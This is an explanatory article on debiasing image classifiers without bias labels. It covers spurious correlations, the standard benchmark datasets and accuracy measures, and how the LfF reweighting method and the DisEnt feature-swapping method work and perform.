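# Debiasing image classifiers without bias labels by synthesising bias-conflicting samples, and where it fails

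## Spurious correlations, bias-conflicting images and the test datasets

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. Training on labelled examples gradually adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its average loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the correct classes. A spurious correlation is a link between the class and some other visible property that holds in the training images but not in general. For example, cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a network can score well on cows by detecting grass. Debiasing means trying to train a classifier that does not depend on such links. Many debiasing methods need someone to annotate the misleading property in every training image. Since about 2020, researchers have developed methods that don't need these annotations. They search the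 training set for the few images that break the correlation, then give those images more weight or make more images like them.

### How a shortcut takes hold

Suppose that in a collection of handwritten digits nearly every 0 is red, nearly every 1 is green, and so on for ten digits and ten colours, but one image in a hundred has a colour that belongs to another digit. A classifier can then fit almost all of the training data by using either shape or colour. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on such data. It correctly classified 50.34% of test images whose colours were independent of the digit, whereas the same kind of network reached 96.41% after training on images without the correlation. When they reversed the task, so that the network had to name the colour and shape was the misleading cue, accuracy was 99.97%, against 100% without the correlation.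 The network relied on the misleading property only when that property was the easier of the two to learn, so a correlation in the data is not enough on its own to do damage.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) offers an explanation of why a network learns the easier property at the expense of the harder one. Each training image corrects the network roughly in proportion to the network's error on it. Once the network has learned to use colour, it classifies 99 in every 100 images correctly, and those images contribute almost no further correction. Only the hundredth image still pushes the network towards using shape. The paper demonstrates this with two classes of points in a plane. After a slight shift of the points made horizontal position sufficient to separate the classes, the network ignored vertical position, which it had previously used.

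Ordinary testing does not reveal this problem, because the test set is usually a random part of the same data and has the same 99-to-1 mixture. A network that uses only colour therefore scores about 99% on it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data from the same source but fails on data from elsewhere. In its example, a network is trained to distinguish stars from moons using images in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated the class. Shape, position and the number of white pixels would all have worked on the original test set, so a score on that set could not show which of them the network was using. In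 a medical example from the same paper, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's rate of pneumonia.

### Terms and counts

The intrinsic attribute is the property that defines the class, here the shape of the digit. The bias attribute, here the colour, correlates with the class in the training data but doesn't define it. Both terms come from *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the method DisEnt. A bias-aligned sample is an image whose bias attribute is the usual one for its class, such as a red 0. A bias-conflicting sample has an unusual bias attribute for its class, such as a green 0. Nam and colleagues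 make the same distinction by calling an image bias-aligned if the shortcut rule classifies it correctly and bias-conflicting if the rule gets it wrong.

The bias-conflicting ratio is the share of training images that are bias-conflicting, written as σ by Arora and Mazumder (2023) in *Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting*. Most experiments use values of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%. A training set of 50,000 images in ten classes has 2,500 bias-conflicting images at σ = 5%, or 250 per class. At σ = 0.5% it has only 250, or 25 per class. Those 25 are spread over nine "wrong" colours, so there are on average fewer than three examples of any particular combination, such as a green 0. Lee and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty of debiasing to this scarcity, because a network can memorise so few images without learning from them what the class looks like.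 *BiasEdit* (2026) includes experiments on fully biased training sets, which have no bias-conflicting images at all (σ = 0).

### How the datasets are built

Researchers can measure whether a method has removed a shortcut only if they know what the shortcut is. They either plant one in an existing dataset or choose a dataset whose annotations already reveal one. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes a trade-off in this choice between shortcuts that people can easily see and shortcuts that are complex. Six datasets recur in this literature, ranging from plainly artificial to roughly natural. However, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best method on one benchmark can do poorly on another.

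| Dataset | Class | Bias attribute | Training images | Usual σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | ten digits | colour | 55,000 to 60,000 | 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ten kinds of object | image corruption | 45,000 to 50,000 | 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% |
| BFFHQ | young or old | gender | 19,200 | 0.5% |
| BAR | six actions | place | 1,941 | none set originally; later 1% and 5% |
| Waterbirds | landbird or waterbird | background | 4,795 | 5% |
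| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 162,770 | 5.7% among blond people |

**Colored MNIST** adds colour to MNIST, a standard set of grey handwritten digits. Nam and colleagues chose ten colours at random and paired each with a digit. A bias-aligned image has its digit's colour, with slight random variation, and a bias-conflicting image has one of the other nine. Their version has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. The version in the DisEnt paper has 55,000 training images, and its bias-conflicting ratios are slightly lower than their labels. The "5%" set has 2,449 bias-conflicting images, or 4.5%, and the "0.5%" set has 249. The shortfall is about a tenth at every ratio, as expected if the images meant to be bias-conflicting were randomly assigned any of the ten colours, so that about one in ten received its digit's usual colour.

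**Corrupted CIFAR-10** applies the same idea to CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of planes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each class goes with one kind of image damage. Three versions are in circulation, and they differ in their lists of corruptions:

- Type 0: snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, spatter, elastic distortion, JPEG compression, pixelation and saturation.
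- Type 1: four kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle), five kinds of blur (Gaussian, defocus, glass, motion and zoom), and the original image without damage.
- The DisEnt version: brightness, contrast, Gaussian noise, frost, elastic distortion, Gaussian blur, defocus blur, impulse noise, saturation and pixelation, all at the most severe of five levels.

Nam and colleagues built Type 0 and Type 1, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images each. Scores are not comparable between versions. Lee and colleagues ran LfF, the reweighting method from *Learning from Failure*, on all three at σ = 1% and obtained 41.54% on Type 0, 42.32% on Type 1 and 33.07% on their own version. A gap of eight or nine points between two papers may therefore be due only to the choice of corruptions.

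**BFFHQ** (Biased FFHQ) consists of real face photographs from Flickr-Faces-HQ. The task is to classify faces as young (aged 10 to 29) or old (40 to 59). In the training set, nearly all the young people are women and nearly all the old people are men, so gender is the bias attribute. Only 96 of the 19,200 training images break this pattern.

Nam and colleagues built **BAR** (Biased Action Recognition) to be a more realistic test. It has six actions, each with a typical place: climbing on a rock wall, diving underwater, fishing on a water surface, racing on a paved track, throwing on a playing field, and vaulting against the sky. They gathered pictures from two research collections and Google Image Search. Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site then answered yes-or-no questions about each picture and drew a box around whatever identified the place. Pictures with the typical place went into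 the training set (1,941 images) and the others into the evaluation set (654). The original BAR thus has no controlled σ, and its classes are small (fishing has 163 training images). *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) later rearranged BAR to have fixed ratios. The 1% version contains 13 bias-conflicting training images across all six classes.

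**Waterbirds** is a set of photomontages. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues pasted birds from one photograph collection onto backgrounds from another, either water (ocean and lake) or land (two kinds of forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the validation set, which researchers use to choose settings, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues balanced it to make comparisons between methods more stable, but warned that tuning would probably be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set, as in a typical application.

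**CelebA** is a large set of celebrity faces with 40 annotated attributes. The usual task is to recognise blond hair, with gender as the bias attribute. This correlation occurs naturally in the data, and the gender imbalance is large only among blond people. The training set has 22,880 images of blond women and only 1,387 of blond men, but its images of people who are not blond are split almost evenly, with 71,629 of women and 66,874 of men. The division into aligned and conflicting images fits CelebA badly because most of the difficulty comes from one small group, the blond men.

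### Three ways to measure accuracy

Unbiased accuracy is accuracy on a test set in which class and bias attribute are uncorrelated. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, give the formal version. A group is one combination of class and bias attribute, so K classes and L values of the bias attribute make K × L groups. The measure is the plain average of the accuracies in all of them:

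unbiased accuracy = (1 / KL) × (sum of the accuracies of all groups)

Ten digits and ten colours give 100 groups, ten of which are bias-aligned. A balanced test set of 10,000 images therefore contains 1,000 bias-aligned images and 9,000 bias-conflicting ones. A classifier that uses only colour gets only the bias-aligned images right and scores 10%, the same as random guessing.

Bias-conflicting accuracy excludes the aligned images, so it distinguishes the colour reader, which scores 0%, from random guessing, which still scores 10%. With ten classes, unbiased accuracy is one tenth of the accuracy on aligned images plus nine tenths of the accuracy on conflicting ones. The network from the opening example had a bias-conflicting accuracy of 44.83%. If it classified every aligned image correctly, its unbiased accuracy should be about 50.3%, which is what Nam and colleagues measured.

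With two classes the choice matters much more, because half of a balanced test set is bias-aligned and a classifier that uses only the shortcut scores 50%. For this reason the DisEnt paper scores BFFHQ on bias-conflicting images only. The 2022 evaluation study by Lee and colleagues reports that a vanilla model, with no debiasing, reached 73.46% on the balanced test set and 48.78% on the conflicting images at σ = 0.5%. The balanced score suggests a mediocre classifier, but the model did no better than chance on the conflicting images, which show young men and old women.

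Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all groups, and it is the standard measure for Waterbirds and CelebA, which have four groups each. Sagawa and colleagues found that a vanilla model had an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds and 60.0% in its worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. They weighted the groups in the Waterbirds average by their share of the skewed training set, so it is not the unbiased accuracy. Worst-group accuracy can depend on few images. The CelebA test set contains 180 images of blond men, so when they are the worst group, each image changes the result by more than half a percentage point.

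### Three levels of supervision

A bias label is an annotation of an image's bias attribute, such as the green colour of a digit or the water background behind a bird. Methods differ in how many bias labels they need, so comparisons that ignore this difference are unfair.

The most demanding methods need bias labels for the whole training set. The standard example is group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues studied. It minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, rather than the average loss, so every training image needs a group label. With strong regularisation, which keeps the network from fitting its training images perfectly, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA.

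Other methods train without bias labels but use them on a small validation set. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, first train an ordinary model for a short time, collect the training images it misclassifies, and then train a second model that gives those images more weight. They chose how long to train the first model and how much weight to add by comparing worst-group accuracy on the labelled validation set, and found that the validation labels were essential for this tuning. The method closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, averaged over two image tasks and two language tasks.

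The strictest setup allows no bias labels, either for training or for choosing settings, and few methods meet it. Lee and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the papers on LfF and DisEnt do not state how they selected their settings or the checkpoint, the saved state of the network used in the final test. The obvious label-free choice is the checkpoint with the best average accuracy on held-back training data, but nearly all of that data is bias-aligned, so this favours the shortcut. Lee and colleagues instead proposed the Align-Conflict score, the harmonic mean 2AC / (A + C) of the accuracies A on aligned and C on conflicting validation images. It is high only if both accuracies are high, but computing it requires bias labels for the validation set. Across nine methods on Colored MNIST at σ = 0.5%, selecting by this score gave a mean unbiased accuracy of 41.34%, against 32.04% when selecting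 by average accuracy. This nine-point gain from the selection rule alone is as large as many papers report for a new method.

Some work has gone further and selected the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the bias-conflicting test images, which *BiasEdit* calls the "prior protocol". This uses the test set's bias labels, even if training uses none. Recent papers do not always distinguish between using bias labels in training and using them to select a checkpoint. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) sorts methods only by whether they have group labels during training, and puts the synthesis of rare samples among the methods that do not. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses a finer division. It reports a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 63.8% for its own method, which needs no bias labels, against 86.7% for *Just Train Twice* with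 validation labels and 91.4% for group DRO with labels throughout. Some of that gap has other causes, since the label-free method leaves the trained network unchanged and was run on a smaller one.

Tsirigotis and colleagues tried to do without bias labels in model selection as well as in training. They pretrained a network on the training images without using the classes, then added a simple linear classifier to predict the class from the network's features. Because such a classifier tends to rely on the shortcut, its predictions can replace the missing bias labels, both in training the final model and in choosing its settings. On several benchmarks, this matched or beat methods that had used real bias labels for validation. Like most label-free debiasing methods, this approach assumes that the easy-to-learn property is the misleading one.

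## Finding the exceptions with a deliberately biased model (2020)

Learning from Failure (LfF), which Nam and colleagues published in 2020, is based on the assumption that the misleading property is the easier one to learn. Other researchers had already trained one network to be biased so that a second could avoid its mistakes, but they had to know what the bias was. In visual question answering, for example, where a system answers questions about pictures, they made a biased network by training it on the questions without the pictures. LfF doesn't require knowledge of the bias. Both its networks train on the same images and class labels, and a change to the loss steers one towards the shortcut.

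### Harmful and harmless bias

Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if training on the biased data gives lower accuracy on an unbiased test set than training on data without the correlation, and benign otherwise. In Colored MNIST, colour is a malignant bias for a network that has to name the digit, while shape is a benign bias for a network that has to name the colour.

Corrupted CIFAR-10 showed the same asymmetry. On Type 0, the correlation reduced accuracy from 80.00% to 22.72% for a network trained to name the object, but only from 99.62% to 98.34% for one trained to name the corruption. The results on Type 1 were almost identical. Each object is paired with one corruption, so the correlation is equally strong in both directions and cannot explain the difference. Nam and colleagues concluded that a bias does harm only when the bias attribute is easier to learn than the class.

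They also tried to vary how easy the bias was to learn. As the corruption on Type 0 went from the mildest of four levels to the most severe, the vanilla model's accuracy fell from 35.37% to 22.72%. This fits the explanation, but severe corruption also hides the object, so the experiment changed the difficulty of both attributes at once. On Colored MNIST, changing how much the colours varied at random made almost no difference. These experiments have no independent measure of "easier", because the evidence that colour is easy for a network to learn is that the network learns it. Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023) rely on the same assumption in *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* and say the field still lacks a theoretical definition of "ease of learning".

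### The order in which a network learns

LfF uses the difference in when a model learns bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images. When the bias was harmful, the loss on bias-aligned images quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting images rose at first and began to fall only once the aligned images were nearly fitted. When the bias was harmless, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable. A high loss early in training is therefore a sign that an image may be bias-conflicting, and computing it requires only the image and its class label.

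Theorists have since proved that this order arises in simplified settings. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a two-layer network whose inputs are long lists of +1s and −1s. The class depends on whether the first two numbers differ, and the third number usually matches the class. The network learns to use the third number first, and exponentially fast. If the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the lists get longer, accuracy tends to 100% on aligned inputs and 0% on conflicting ones, even with enough data to learn the true rule without the shortcut present. When the share of exceptions is fixed, they found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule as well. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves for another simplified model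 that the spurious feature is learned faster early on if it is frequent and strong enough relative to the feature that defines the class.

The order is less reliable when the two attributes are similarly difficult. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) used artificial data that let them set the complexity of each. When the spurious feature was much simpler, the network learned it in a separate early phase, and the errors of a network stopped at that point identified the exceptions well. In a harder case, the network learned both features at the same time. The images flagged by two methods that rely on early errors, one of them *Just Train Twice*, then overlapped poorly with the true exceptions, with fewer than half of the images in either set appearing in both. Giving the flagged images more weight did not raise worst-group accuracy. Qiu and colleagues did not test LfF, but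 it depends on the same early separation. The assumption remains common, and *Let Samples Speak* (2025) describes it as representative of methods that use no prior knowledge of the bias.

### Training the biased network

A classifier assigns a probability to each class. Let p be the probability it gives to the correct one. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so the images that the network gets most wrong have the largest influence on training. For LfF's biased network this is a drawback. The images it gets wrong are mostly the bias-conflicting ones, and fitting them would teach it the shape of the digit. LfF therefore trains it with generalised cross-entropy:

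GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

The setting q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the formula becomes ordinary cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is 1 − p. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) introduced the loss to make networks less affected by images with wrong class labels. Setting q = 1 resists such errors best but makes learning slow. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a network trained with an equivalent loss never exceeded 38.29% accuracy in 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data), while cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven. An intermediate q balances resistance to label errors against learning speed, and Nam and colleagues took q = 0.7 from this earlier paper. In effect, LfF makes its biased network treat a green 0 as a mislabelled image.

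The gradient, which determines how each image corrects the network, shows how this works:

gradient of GCE = p^q × gradient of cross-entropy

With q = 0.7, the factor p^q is 0.93 for an image with p = 0.9 and 0.20 for an image with p = 0.1. Under cross-entropy, the correction to the network's score for the right class is proportional to 1 − p, so it is nine times as large for the second image as for the first. The extra factor reduces that ratio to about two. At p = 0.01 the factor is only 0.04, and the correction is less than half as large as at p = 0.9. The process reinforces itself because, once the network begins to use colour, p rises on the aligned images and falls on the conflicting ones, which then have even less influence.

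### Weighting images for the debiased network

The debiased network trains alongside the biased one. Each round of LfF has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of training images at random (256 in these experiments).
2. Update the biased network to reduce its generalised cross-entropy on the batch.
3. Compute the ordinary cross-entropy loss of both networks on each image, and from these the weight W.
4. Update the debiased network to reduce its cross-entropy, with each image's loss multiplied by W.

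The weight, which Nam and colleagues call the relative difficulty score, is

W = loss_B / (loss_B + loss_D)

where loss_B is the loss of the biased network and loss_D that of the debiased network. Suppose that a green 0 has a loss of 3.0 in the biased network and 1.0 in the debiased one. Its weight is 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75. A red 0 with losses of 0.1 and 0.4 gets 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

Weights like these would not be enough to overcome the imbalance. If one image in a hundred is bias-conflicting, the 99 aligned images at 0.2 have a combined weight of 19.8, against 0.75 for the exception. The biased network has to be almost certain about the aligned images. If its loss on them is 0.001 instead of 0.1, W falls to about 0.0025 and their combined weight to 0.25. It also has to stay wrong about the exceptions. If both networks learned at the same pace, W would be 0.5 for every image and the method would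 reduce to ordinary training.

Nam and colleagues confirmed this by replacing generalised cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy in the biased network and leaving the rest of LfF unchanged. On Colored MNIST at σ = 1%, accuracy was 49.90%, no better than the vanilla model's 50.34%, whereas the full method reached 74.01%. On both types of Corrupted CIFAR-10, the altered version gained only about two points over the vanilla model, against roughly 20 for the full method. The training curves on Colored MNIST may explain the difference. A network trained with cross-entropy learned to classify about half of the bias-conflicting images correctly, while one trained with generalised cross-entropy stayed close to random guessing. However, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* that LfF's biased network still learns something from the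 few bias-conflicting images in its training data, which brings their weights closer to those of the bias-aligned images.

Nam and colleagues deliberately gave the formula for W no settings to tune. In practice, they compute W from a moving average of each loss, with a decay of 0.7, because the raw losses fluctuate. According to Vandenhirtz and colleagues, LfF also divides each loss by the largest loss in the image's class.

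### Results in 2020

Nam and colleagues used a small network with three hidden layers for Colored MNIST and ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, for Corrupted CIFAR-10. They ran each experiment three times. The table gives the mean unbiased accuracy in per cent. For comparison, it includes group DRO, which uses bias labels for the whole training set.

| Dataset | σ | Vanilla | LfF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
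| Colored MNIST | 5% | 77.63 | 85.39 | 84.50 |
| | 2% | 62.29 | 80.48 | 76.30 |
| | 1% | 50.34 | 74.01 | 71.33 |
| | 0.5% | 35.34 | 63.39 | 59.67 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, Type 0 | 5% | 45.24 | 59.95 | 53.15 |
| | 2% | 30.21 | 49.43 | 40.19 |
| | 1% | 22.72 | 41.37 | 32.11 |
| | 0.5% | 17.93 | 31.66 | 29.26 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, Type 1 | 5% | 41.27 | 58.57 | 57.92 |
| | 2% | 28.29 | 48.75 | 46.12 |
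| | 1% | 20.71 | 41.29 | 39.57 |
| | 0.5% | 17.37 | 34.11 | 34.25 |

LfF improved on the vanilla model in every row. The gain on Colored MNIST grew as exceptions became rarer, from 8 points at σ = 5% to 28 at σ = 0.5%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5%, LfF nearly doubled accuracy but still misclassified about two thirds of the test images. It also did worse than the vanilla model on bias-aligned images. On Type 0 at σ = 1%, accuracy on bias-conflicting images rose from 14.24% to 39.55%. Together with the unbiased accuracies, these figures imply that accuracy on aligned images fell from about 99% to 58%. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a network that ignores the corruption can't use it to classify the aligned images.

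More surprisingly, LfF beat group DRO in 11 of the 12 rows without using any bias labels. Group DRO was ahead only on Type 1 at σ = 0.5%, by 0.14 points. This doesn't show that the labels were useless, because group DRO optimises for the worst group, while the table reports the average. With ten classes and ten colours or corruptions, group DRO also has to handle 100 groups, most of which contain only a few images at low σ. Sagawa and colleagues also got their good results with strong regularisation, which Nam and colleagues do not list among their training settings.

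On CelebA, which has only four groups, LfF and group DRO were closer in accuracy. With hair colour as the class and gender as the bias attribute, unbiased accuracy was 70.25% for the vanilla model, 84.24% for LfF and 85.43% for group DRO. The second task, recognising heavy make-up, was harder. LfF had the best unbiased accuracy, at 66.20% against 64.88% for group DRO. On bias-conflicting images, however, LfF scored 45.48%, below group DRO's 50.24% but above the vanilla model's 33.75%.

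For BAR, Nam and colleagues started from a network already trained on other images. LfF raised average accuracy from 51.85% to 62.98% and improved on the vanilla model for all six actions. Accuracy on climbing rose from 59.05% to 79.36%, but accuracy on throwing rose only from 28.62% to 33.72%, or about four images out of 85. It is also less clear what LfF corrected here, because the training set was meant to contain only pictures with the typical place and so should have had few or no exceptions to find. Nam and colleagues attribute the gain to greater weight on relatively hard training images, which need not be bias-conflicting.

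LfF did less well in a 2021 comparison by Liu and colleagues, who measured worst-group accuracy and tuned every method with bias labels on the validation set. LfF reached 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA, better than the vanilla model (72.6% and 47.2%) but well below group DRO (91.4% and 88.9%). Liu and colleagues' own method, *Just Train Twice*, also beat LfF on both datasets. When they tuned LfF for average accuracy, which needs no bias labels, its worst-group accuracy dropped to 44.1% and 24.4%, far below the vanilla model tuned with labels. LfF trains without bias labels, but in these tests it needed some for validation to perform well.

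Vandenhirtz and colleagues repeated the Colored MNIST experiments, generating a new dataset for each run. At σ = 0.5%, LfF again scored much higher than the vanilla model (60.42% against 43.70%). At σ = 5%, it scored lower (81.18% against 85.48%), and the gap widened as the exceptions became more common. This is a concern for anyone who applies LfF to data that may be unbiased.

### What reweighting cannot do

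Multiplying an image's loss by ten has much the same effect as showing the network that image ten times. At σ = 0.5%, the Colored MNIST training set that Nam and colleagues used has about 30 bias-conflicting images of each digit. LfF can give those 30 more weight, but it adds no new handwritten shapes. If none of the 7s is slanted, the network has to learn about slanted 7s from aligned images, where colour still predicts the digit and LfF has reduced the weight. A large network can also memorise so few images, in which case a higher weight only makes it memorise them sooner.

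The weights can lose their effect during long training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, this changed how often the networks classified images as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs there was no clear relation between the weights and the predictions. This happens because a network that can fit every training image does not have to trade errors on one against errors on another. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameter values, restored part of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

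Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved a version of this for methods that change the image weights during training. In a linear model with more parameters than training images, every update adds some multiple of the training images to the model, whatever their weights, so the model can only move within the space those images span. If no image is a combination of the others, exactly one point in that space fits them all perfectly. Weighted and unweighted training therefore produce the same model if they start from the same place and drive the error to zero. Zhai and colleagues extended the result to very wide neural networks, provided each image's weight settles at a value above zero.

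The gains that Nam and colleagues measured are consistent with the theorem, because it describes the end point of indefinitely long training and because LfF's weights for aligned images may approach zero instead of settling above it. The theorem suggests that much of the benefit of reweighting depends on when training stops and how strongly it is regularised, which fits the sensitivity to tuning that Liu and colleagues observed.

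Adding different bias-conflicting images avoids this limitation because it changes the images the network has to fit. In 2021 Lee and colleagues found in an experiment that the variety of these images mattered more than how often the network was trained on them. Their method, DisEnt, keeps LfF's biased network and weights but uses them to help create new examples. Arora and Mazumder later did the same for small training sets, where even fewer exceptions are available for reweighting.

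## Making new exceptions by swapping features and translating images (2021)

If reweighting is limited by too little variety among the exceptions, a network should learn more from many exceptions it rarely sees than from a few it sees constantly. Lee and colleagues tested this before introducing DisEnt. They trained networks on Colored MNIST and their own version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, in batches of 256 images, and varied both the pool of bias-conflicting images and how many each batch contained.

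The larger pool came from the training set with σ = 5% and the smaller from the set with σ = 1%. For Colored MNIST, the larger pool held 2,449 images and the smaller held 491. For Corrupted CIFAR-10, they held 2,242 and 442. Each batch contained either 128 exceptions (half the batch) or 2 (about 1%). The table gives unbiased accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Pool | Exceptions per batch | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
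|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 5% | 128 | 83.77 | 46.99 |
| σ = 1% | 128 | 67.19 | 33.08 |
| σ = 5% | 2 | 77.97 | 36.66 |
| σ = 1% | 2 | 49.91 | 23.98 |

Two exceptions per batch from the large pool gave better results than 128 from the small one. On Colored MNIST, the network scored almost 11 points higher with the large pool, even though each image in that pool came up only about once every 1,200 batches, compared with about once every four for the small pool. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the advantage was under 4 points. How often the network saw exceptions also mattered there, since going from 2 to 128 per batch added 10 points even with the large pool.

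Lee and colleagues concluded that the diversity of the exceptions, meaning different valid forms of the same class such as thick, narrow, tilted and scribbled digits, matters more than how often the network sees them. However, they did not measure diversity, and the larger pool has five times as many images, so the experiment cannot separate variety from quantity. That would require two pools of equal size, one with varied handwriting and one without. The distinction matters for synthesis because a method can produce any number of new images without making them more varied. Both pools also contained only real exceptions from the dataset, so the result shows the value of more real exceptions but leaves open whether synthetic ones are as good.

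The bias-aligned training images have the variety that the exceptions lack. At σ = 1%, Colored MNIST has 54,509 of them, with widely varied handwriting but nearly always in the expected colour. Two methods from 2021 try to combine their shapes with other colours. DisEnt works on a network's internal features, and BiaSwap works on the images themselves.

### How DisEnt swaps features

DisEnt has two encoders, each of which turns an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The intrinsic encoder E_i should represent the digit's shape in a vector z_i, and the bias encoder E_b should represent its colour in a vector z_b. Each encoder has its own linear classifier, C_i or C_b, which predicts the class from the two vectors joined end to end, z = [z_i; z_b].

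Nothing in this layout makes one encoder learn shape and the other colour. That is the job of the loss, which follows LfF:

L_dis = W × CE(C_i(z), y) + λ_dis × GCE(C_b(z), y)

Here y is the class, CE is cross-entropy, GCE is generalised cross-entropy and λ_dis is a constant. W is LfF's weight, with C_b as the biased network and C_i as the debiased one. The first term makes the intrinsic branch focus on images that the bias branch gets wrong, and the second pushes the bias branch towards the easy attribute.

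Since each classifier receives both vectors, the loss of C_i could also train E_b, which would then start to learn shape. DisEnt prevents this by stopping gradients so that the loss of C_i updates only C_i and E_i, and the loss of C_b updates only C_b and E_b.

The intrinsic branch still learns mainly from the few real exceptions, so DisEnt creates more by randomly shuffling the bias vectors among the images in each batch while keeping the intrinsic vectors in place. For example, a batch might contain a red 0 and a green 1, both bias-aligned. If the encoders work as intended, the 0 gives one vector for its round shape and one for red, and the 1 gives one for its upright stroke and one for green. Swapping the bias vectors produces the features of a green 0 and a red 1. DisEnt doesn't generate images of these digits, because the classifiers need only the vectors.

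For the green 0, C_i has to answer 0, while C_b has to answer 1, the class of the image that supplied the colour. The loss for swapped features is

L_swap = W × CE(C_i(z_swap), y) + λ_b × GCE(C_b(z_swap), ỹ)

where y is the class of the image that supplied the intrinsic vector and ỹ that of the image that supplied the bias vector. The total loss is L_dis + λ_swap × L_swap.

In this formula W is the weight of the original image, before the swap. Suppose the red 0 has a weight of 0.2 and C_i gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 after the swap. The cross-entropy is 0.51, so the synthetic green 0 contributes about 0.10 to the loss. A real green 0 with a weight of 0.75 and the same probability would contribute 0.38. Each synthetic exception therefore counts for less than a real one, but there are far more synthetic ones. With ten equally common classes, about nine swaps in ten combine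 features from different classes. With two classes only about half do, and the rest usually reproduce a bias-aligned combination.

Swapping starts only after 10,000 training updates, which is about 46 passes through the data on Colored MNIST. Before then, the bias vector may still contain some information about shape. If it does, a swap would give C_i shape information from a 1 with the label 0, which amounts to training on a wrong label.

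### How much the swapping adds

Lee and colleagues used a small network with three hidden layers for Colored MNIST and ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, for the other datasets. The table gives unbiased accuracy in per cent, except for BFFHQ, where it gives accuracy on bias-conflicting images.

| Dataset | σ | Vanilla | LfF | DisEnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 82.17 | 80.57 | 89.66 |
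| | 2% | 65.86 | 71.03 | 84.79 |
| | 1% | 52.09 | 61.89 | 81.73 |
| | 0.5% | 35.19 | 52.50 | 65.22 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 39.42 | 50.27 | 51.13 |
| | 2% | 30.06 | 39.91 | 41.78 |
| | 1% | 25.82 | 33.07 | 36.49 |
| | 0.5% | 23.08 | 28.57 | 29.95 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 56.87 | 62.20 | 63.87 |

DisEnt has the highest score in every row, but its lead over LfF is large only on Colored MNIST (9 to 20 points). The lead is 1 to 3.5 points on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and less than 2 on BFFHQ. The BFFHQ lead is small compared with the differences between laboratories. For example, the 2022 evaluation study by Lee, Lee and colleagues measured 48.78% for a vanilla model at the same σ, eight points below the vanilla score here.

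Even the lead on Colored MNIST depends on how well LfF was run. In *SelecMix*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison on the DisEnt team's released datasets. At σ = 1%, DisEnt scored 80.20%, close to its original result, but LfF scored 78.64%, almost 17 points above the figure in the DisEnt paper. This cut DisEnt's lead from 20 points to less than 2. DisEnt was still ahead at every ratio, by 3.5 points at σ = 0.5% and 0.4 at σ = 5%. This fits the idea that synthetic exceptions help most where real ones are scarcest, though the effect is much smaller than first reported.

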